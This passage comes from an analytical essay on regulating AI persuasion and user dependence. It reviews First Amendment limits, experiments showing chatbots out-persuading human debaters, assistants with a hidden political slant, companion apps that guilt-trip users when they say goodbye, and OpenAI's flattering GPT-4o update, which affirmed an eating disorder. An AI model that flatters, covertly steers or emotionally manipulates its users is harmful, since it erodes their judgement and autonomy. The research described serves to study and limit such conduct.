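Goldman is right about some features but not all of them. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a legislator could write the rule without mentioning what the chatbot says. A limit of one unprompted message a day to users who have closed the app could be written this way. It would restrain the companion app in Case C whether its messages sounded hurt or cheerful, and courts are generally less strict with rules that ignore content. A ban on flattery could not, because an inspector would have to read the conversation and decide how much praise the user deserved. The flattered man in Case A would therefore have to rely mostly on suing afterward, when he could at least point to the money he lost.

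Hidden sponsorship is easier to regulate. If a phone company pays for an assistant to recommend its plan, the recommendation is close to an advertisement and the payment is a plain fact, so a duty to disclose the payment should get the most lenient test. The law is less certain when a political campaign pays secretly. In Kohls, California asked for the milder test that courts use for campaign finance disclosure, and Mendez refused. But he was considering a label on a satirist's own video. Telling voters that a campaign paid for an answer is much closer to ordinary campaign finance disclosure.

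The hardest case is a company that steers its users without being paid to. Suppose the owner of the assistant in Case B dislikes the ballot measure, tunes the model to favour arguments against it and tells nobody. A newspaper may slant its coverage without announcing the slant, and on Barthold's view of editorial control an AI company may do the same. A law that forced the company to disclose its slant would be hard to defend under X Corp. In that case, the Ninth Circuit considered a similar example, a law that would require social media companies to disclose their managers' political affiliations. The judges said this disclosure could not count as mere commercial speech, even though some users might want it in case the content was skewed.

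The right to receive information supports the company's case much less. It exists so that people can judge ideas for themselves, and a voter who thinks he is reading a neutral summary can't allow for a slant he doesn't know about. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and all see the same article, while an assistant's answers are private and may differ between users. The company's defenders can say that people can leave an assistant more easily than a government. That difference is important, but a user who doesn't know about the steering has no reason to leave.

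So the First Amendment may well protect silent steering, even though one of the main reasons for free speech counts against protecting it. It would not protect a company that had falsely advertised its assistant as neutral. A less intrusive form of disclosure may also be possible. The judges in X Corp. suggested that a state might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without giving its reasons for removing them, though they declined to say whether this would be constitutional. The equivalent for an assistant would be a sample of its answers about a ballot measure. Outsiders could then check the answers for a slant without any official having to decide what voters should believe.

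### Doubts about the danger

The second argument, which doesn't depend on the Constitution, is that fears about AI misinformation are overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) concluded this about three common fears: that generative AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each person.

They argued that more misinformation has little effect because there is already far more of it online than anyone reads. A small group of very active people consume most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Improving the quality of misinformation matters little if most people never see it. People read so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before they read more misinformation.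 A propagandist who tailors messages still has to pay to reach each person, and the evidence that personalised political advertising works better is weak.

The 2024 elections seemed to support them. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. In a collection they cite from the American election, fakes made with ordinary editing or none at all were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. They concluded that the real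 problem is demand, because people look for stories that fit what they already believe.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that persuading large numbers of people is difficult by any method. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *The AI Election Panic*, warns that exaggerated fears about elections could lead governments to restrict legitimate expression.

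Persuasion by AI can also do good. Simon and Altay call persuasion essential to democracy because it lets societies settle disputes without force. Besides the research on conspiracy theories, they cite experiments in which conversations with chatbots eased worries about a vaccine and reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants. AI could also bring political information to linguistic minorities and first-time voters, whom the mainstream media often neglect. A legal limit on how persuasive a model may be would restrict all of these uses. If the law limited only harmful persuasion, an official would have to decide which changes of mind are good, and few officials would agree on subjects like immigration.

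Simon and Altay concede that bad actors could use the same ability. They think models persuade mostly by giving people facts, which should favour positions with good evidence, but they admit that a model can present facts selectively. The assistant in Case B could do that without saying anything false.

The sceptics were largely right about deepfakes in 2024, but much of their argument concerns false content that has to compete for strangers' attention. An assistant already has its users' attention because they asked it a question. Simon and Altay reported in 2025 that only 7% of people used generative AI to get news, though that was already a great many people. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that by August 2026 millions were using chatbots to find or create information about elections.

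Simon and Altay reply that a chatbot's mistakes resemble those of friends and relatives, which people cope with every day. The comparison works for a single mistake but not for a consistent slant. If 10 million people ask their friends about a ballot measure, many of the friends' errors will cancel out, but if they all ask one assistant that slants its answers the same way for everyone, its errors will add up.

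Counting deepfakes also tends to miss this kind of influence, because private conversations, unlike fake videos, usually leave nothing for journalists to find and catalogue. Kapoor and Narayanan counted chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions as non-deceptive. That is fair if the question is what propagandists intend, but wrong answers can still mislead voters.

The sceptics' early work barely covers Cases A and C. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation. Given how many people use companion apps, the relationships are no longer speculative. The dependence in Case C doesn't involve misinformation.

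The threat of legal consequences may be one reason there was so little deception in the 2024 elections. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If the law did deter deception, the quiet elections are weaker evidence for keeping it out of persuasion. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, also warn that the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

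## How far conversations with AI change beliefs and votes

In experiments, a chatbot told to change someone's mind can often do so in about ten minutes, and does so better than a campaign advertisement or a champion debater. This is evidence against Simon and Altay's main reason for not panicking, which was that people are hard to persuade by any method. But the effect seems to be much smaller when people aren't paid to have the conversation, and most of it fades within months.

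### What one conversation can do

Much of this research grew out of work on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it with facts believed it less afterward, and that the change lasted at least two months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite a review in which nine such trials weakened conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A shift of that size takes someone from the middle of a group to about the 67th percentile.

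In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally in both groups, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive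 combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

These are points on a scale, not votes, and someone who moves from 30 to 40 still opposes the policy. About 40% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI change voters' views in real elections: the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the three national contests, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates over a few rounds of conversation. Voters moved towards the candidate they liked less, by more than video advertisements usually move people. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more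 than a month. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so it is unclear how well the result would apply to a real campaign. The models' claims were less accurate on one side than the other, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots and a campaign-style video in one experiment, because comparisons across studies with different participants can mislead. Conversations with four models raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5 points. Whether someone supports a policy is closer to a vote than a rating on a scale is, but the researchers measured support within minutes of the conversation.

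Models can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with a model could raise the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. A developer that tested a model's effect on only opinions or only behaviour could therefore miss its effect on the other.

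### Models against human persuaders

Early comparisons between models and people gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that context, such as the topic and setting, explained much of the disagreement between studies. The human persuaders were also often weak, since many studies used ordinary online workers with little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by offering the human persuaders bonuses, and the models were still more persuasive.

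Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for people who could persuade better than AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept the best. They hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The most persuasive people in each of these groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

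| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up agreeing with it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person.

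The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it helped at most a little. The AI normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Most of its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, not from any special insight into people.

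The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus, and either an AI or a canvasser asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

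### Whether more capable models persuade better

The evidence only partly supports the idea that a model's persuasive power rises steadily with its general ability. If persuasive power did rise this way, regulators could use ability, or even computing power, to decide which models to worry about.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points. The pattern was clear among models that the researchers had post-trained identically (post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers), but it largely disappeared among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the study's trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing.

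The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, by teaching a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive and sending that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Training the small model had taken about 7.5 × 10^23 computing operations, roughly a thirteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of California's for a frontier model, so a law based only on thresholds like these would not cover it. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't quite show that a small model can do this alone.

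Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral appeals or canvassers' listening techniques worked less well than the simple instruction. Personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both results support the sceptics' doubts about microtargeting, although neither study tested an assistant with months of information about its user.

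The persuasive models all made a lot of factual claims, and each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Claims also became less accurate as models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so lying didn't seem to be what persuaded people. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

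Chen and colleagues later tested the same instruction about facts and found no overall benefit. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. The ranking of developers was more stable. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 at about 15. Grok 4 was last, at 11.8.

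Chen and colleagues attribute the models' lead over advertisements to recent gains in general ability, because older Claude models only matched advertisements in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. That could be right, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation and followed different instructions. Grok 4 also fits the explanation poorly, because it persuaded people least even though its score on a difficult exam for AI systems was about twice that of an OpenAI model released a few months earlier.

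More capable models do seem to be more persuasive, but training and instructions can easily matter more. There is also little sign yet that AI is rapidly becoming more persuasive. The AIs that beat the debaters in 2025 and 2026, some of them much newer than GPT-4o, moved people about 13 points, compared with nearly 12 for the better version of GPT-4o in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and control groups.

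### A campaign that uses a model

A campaign that wants to persuade voters with a chatbot first has to get them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what this would cost. In their experiment, a video and a chatbot each raised support for an immigration policy by about five percentage points, measured five weeks later. They then calculated the cost per persuaded voter for each method.

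The estimate for the video assumes that only 1% of its effect would remain in real life, where people ignore most advertisements. A campaign would then have to show the video 2,000 times to persuade one person, which would cost $100 at $50 per 1,000 views. Recruiting people to talk to the chatbot through advertisements on Meta cost $3.68 per conversation. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting them through a survey company cost $2.39. If one conversation in 20 persuades somebody, the chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter.

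The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers, as they acknowledge, discounted the video's effect by 99% and the chatbot's by nothing. The median expert they surveyed expected 14% of the video's effect to survive outside the experiment. At that rate, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot's cost also depends on when the conversation takes place. If the effect had faded to the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after several months, even the cheapest method would cost about $126.

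Getting people to talk to the chatbot is a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, only 73 had a real exchange with the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. That could decide a close state if enough of those votes were cast there, but it is a small number for an advertisement shown to half the country's adults. A "vote" here also means support for one policy, and field experiments that Simon and Altay cite suggest that people give up a party or a presidential candidate less easily.

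Participants in these experiments heard a model argue for one side and then answered a survey. In a real campaign, a voter might hear an equally persuasive model argue for the other side the next day, and the two effects could largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then shift to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

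Text messages partly solve the exposure problem because a campaign can start the conversation. In the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns tried out AI that exchanges texts with voters, to collect more people's views and in some cases to win them over, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But people expect texts to be short, and the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when its messages were short. An AI that texts voters may therefore be about as persuasive as a very good volunteer. It would still be valuable to a campaign, since such volunteers are scarce and can't text a million people at once.

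### An assistant that leans one way

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to buy anyone's attention. About half of American adults reported using AI chatbots in 2026, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). On the eve of the midterms, McQue reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who used AI to research their ballots and choose between candidates.

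Conversations about elections are a small part of what people use assistants for. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. But a small share of conversations can still involve many people. If election questions were spread evenly, someone who had 20 conversations a month would have about a one in ten chance of asking one that month. In practice, these questions probably cluster among people who follow politics closely, whose minds are harder to change.

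An AI assistant can influence people without being told to persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that discussed an issue in their usual way with models told to argue a side. Models discussing the issue as usual shifted people slightly towards the model's own leaning, and telling models to argue a side added 10.6 percentage points. An unintended slant is therefore likely to influence people much less than a deliberate one, although it could affect everyone who asks about the issue.

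Velez and colleagues ran the best test so far of a deliberate, hidden slant. They built an assistant with most of ChatGPT's features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the first group, the assistant looked for natural openings over eight weeks to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, which is a regular government payment to everyone. The second group used an unmodified assistant. The third group also used an unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

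The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

One reason was that the assistant had few opportunities to persuade. The researchers chose basic income because it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs or money, and they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The assistant still mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the first group never came across it. The mentions were also weak. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but they were no more persuaded than other users.

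This is good evidence against the idea that a company could change a population's politics by slipping arguments into chats about recipes and spreadsheets. It is less informative about Case B, where voters bring up the ballot measure themselves. A smaller experiment within the same study is closer to that situation. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a balanced account of the pros and cons and others a more favourable one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as open persuasion on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

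So an assistant can have a real effect by slanting its answers on a subject the user chose. The shift of half a percentage point in Case B looks modest by comparison. That estimate might still be too high for a measure that dominates the news, because people who already have firm opinions change them less, and few voters would discuss social media with a chatbot for as long as paid participants do.

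Hidden persuasion also carries a commercial risk. Users of the slanted assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to go on using it, though they didn't use it less during the study. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT, and it was less persuasive to those who had been warned that it was biased against their party. Such warnings can help only if someone discovers the slant in time.

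None of these studies measured how anyone voted in November 2026. Velez and colleagues finished their survey on 1 October and asked about a hypothetical policy. By early December, no published study appeared to have measured whether chatbots or AI texts had changed votes in the midterms. Effects of a point or less may be impossible to detect from election results alone.

### What each view can claim

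The experiments on voting show that AI can have a kind of influence that consumer law barely covers. People who would leave AI persuasion to consumer law can still point out that the donation experiment involved real money, which is what consumer law protects best. They can also say that companies have some commercial reason not to manipulate their users' politics.

People who want manipulation listed as a severe risk were right that models would become better persuaders than most people, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion at about the time this happened. Mowshowitz worried about a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, but the evidence doesn't yet show one. Even the AIs that beat champion debaters failed to win over about half of their opponents, and most of the average effect was gone within ten months. The findings on training and instructions are also a problem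 for any test that a developer runs only once before release. GPT-5 was almost twice as persuasive under one instruction as under another, and a customer could write either instruction.

This research does most to support rules based on reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion. But the number of users is a crude measure of exposure. An assistant with 100 million users may have only a few million conversations about an election, so a regulator would also need to know the number of those conversations.

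Velez and colleagues found large effects in surveys and small ones in ordinary life, as the sceptics had predicted. The sceptics have a harder time defending Simon and Altay's argument that models persuade mainly with facts, which should favour whichever side has the better evidence. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. If that holds outside the laboratory, the advantage goes to the side whose model makes more claims, whether or not they are true.

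## How far chatbots make people dependent

Researchers know less about dependence, which takes weeks or months to develop, than about persuasion, which a chatbot can achieve in ten minutes. The lawsuits over users' suicides show how bad the worst cases can be but not how common they are. Dependence could be a rare problem that mostly affects people who were already ill or isolated. It could be a product defect, which a company can cause and fix. Or it could be a widespread harm, with millions of people each relying a little less on their friends and their own judgement. Consumer and liability law can deal with a defect but can do little about a small harm spread across the population.

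### Why a chatbot can be hard to leave

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate or compare answers, then adjusting the model to give more of the kind they favour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that this can reward flattery, because most ratings record whether an answer pleased someone at the time, not whether it helped them later. The man in Case A, who lost his savings on an imaginary discovery, would probably have given a high rating to every message that called him a genius.

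Users can become attached to a chatbot's human-like persona. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or confiding in the user. The average score rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

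There is little evidence so far that memory makes users more attached to a chatbot, though it might be expected to, since a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce can ask how he is coping. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants had a model that remembered their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it made little difference to how attached they became.

Some companion apps also discourage people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Many suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer without them, and some described physically holding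 the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way. It is less clear that the other companies intended the behaviour, because on three of the apps GPT-4o talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those told that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds, mostly out of curiosity. Other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time under any of the tactics, which is a good reason to call them manipulation. But keeping people in a chat for about 80 more seconds is far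 from making them dependent. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

The pressure can be more personal in a long relationship. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companion chatbots that said they needed the user and made their love conditional on the user's commitment. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Interviews like these show how someone can come to feel responsible for a chatbot's happiness, but not how many users have such experiences.

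### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering, which showed how quickly a change in training can affect everyone who uses a chatbot. The company wanted ChatGPT to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information. One change trained the model to give answers like those that users had rated with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

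Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides praising people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions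 to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattering version of GPT‑4o was in general use for four or five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither of the company's accounts includes an estimate of how many people the model harmed. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it couldn't measure them well.

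OpenAI used an ordinary measure of customer satisfaction that rewarded the wrong behaviour and then made it harder to notice, though nobody at the company set out to manipulate anyone. The episode is a very good example for people who think dependence is a product defect. It also gives some support to those who want developers to test for manipulation before release, since a single update changed the model for everyone and a test might have caught the problem.

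But OpenAI undid the update within days, partly because the flattery was so obvious. This is some evidence against the fear that manipulated people will not want a remedy, though a model that became slightly more flattering every month might attract far fewer complaints.

### How many users show signs of dependence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The table gives the figures.

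| Possible signs of | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Only the last row concerns dependence. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Other writers have sometimes merged the categories. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.07% as the share of users at risk of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but this figure leaves out the suicidal users, whom OpenAI counted separately and found to be about twice as numerous.

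All of these estimates are rough. OpenAI's detection system flags some people who are well, because a stricter system would miss too many who aren't, and the company warns that the figures may change substantially. A weekly share is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year, since they could be the same people every week or different ones.

OpenAI doesn't compare its users with the general population. People become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot, so the first two rows can't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The attachment in the third row does depend on using ChatGPT, but there is no way to know how these people would be living without it. Some might have more friends, and others might have nobody to talk to.

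Sharma and colleagues looked for a broader problem they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to believe something false, or to make judgements or act in ways that don't fit their own values. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300.

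A conversation can have the potential to disempower a user without doing any harm. By the researchers' definition, even a doctor has this potential, because the patient depends on what the doctor says. The AI detected signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of those who acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and immediately regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

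Potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal conversations. It was at least moderate in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Claude sometimes agreed too readily with what users already believed, and users usually sought this agreement. It rarely made things up. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is the same kind of signal that misled OpenAI.

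Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. The models may have become worse, or people may have become more willing to confide in them.

### Whether the chatbot is the cause

Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so experiments give the best evidence of what chatbot use causes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also assigned some people to personal topics and some to impersonal ones, and let the rest choose.

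People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so this doesn't establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which reduces this problem but doesn't account for events during the study. For example, a woman whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth, without one causing the other.

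In the randomized parts of the study, people who used ChatGPT's expressive voice were, surprisingly, less dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time. A warmer design doesn't always create more dependence. However, people with the expressive voice also used ChatGPT for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for those who typed. If the voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people with equal usage would hide that harm.

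Kirk and colleagues tested warmth more directly. They altered the internal workings of a Llama model so they could increase or decrease its relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people with the warm versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also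 about emotional subjects, there was one more for every 11 people.

Those are high rates, but the pattern is much milder than an addiction. It would fit someone who found the chats a little duller each week but felt a little sadder to stop. The comparison is also with a deliberately cold model, not with having no chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers detected no benefit or harm from the warm versions to people's emotional health or social lives.

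A smaller trial did include people who had no chatbot. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games instead. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

These trials are reassuring about the average user over a month, but they are far too small to rule out rare harm. If 0.15% of users become unusually attached, a trial of 183 people would most likely include none, and even the MIT and OpenAI study would include only one or two. Ethics boards would also stop a trial that was making its participants severely dependent.

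Conversations with AI seem to change whom people want to confide in. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, including those who had wanted a human. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, 2026) reports that in the 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations about personal matters lowered people's preference for human support by 10.3% and raised their preference for AI by 11.6%.

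This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that people assigned to personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. People can prefer to tell ChatGPT about their problems and still not miss it when it is unavailable.

The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically. The link may also not be causal, because people whose lives were getting worse may have both withdrawn from their friends and turned to an AI companion.

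### Misfortune, defect or public harm

Many of the people in trouble seem to have had problems before they turned to a chatbot. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and some of those users described abuse, bereavement or suicidal thoughts. Some users asked Claude what to do before almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. But isolation explains only part of the dependence. In conversations that showed at least moderate reliance, only about a quarter of the users seemed to have no working support from other people. The warm models in the British trial also affected the participants, who were ordinary adults.

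The evidence for a defect is stronger, at least for particular features. Flourish worked without guilt-tripping its users, and OpenAI removed the worst of GPT-4o's flattery in less than a week. OpenAI also estimates that, in conversations about emotional reliance, a later update cut replies that broke its own guidelines by about 80%. The figure doesn't measure whether users became less dependent, but it does show that a company can change how its chatbot responds to these users, which makes it harder to blame the users alone.

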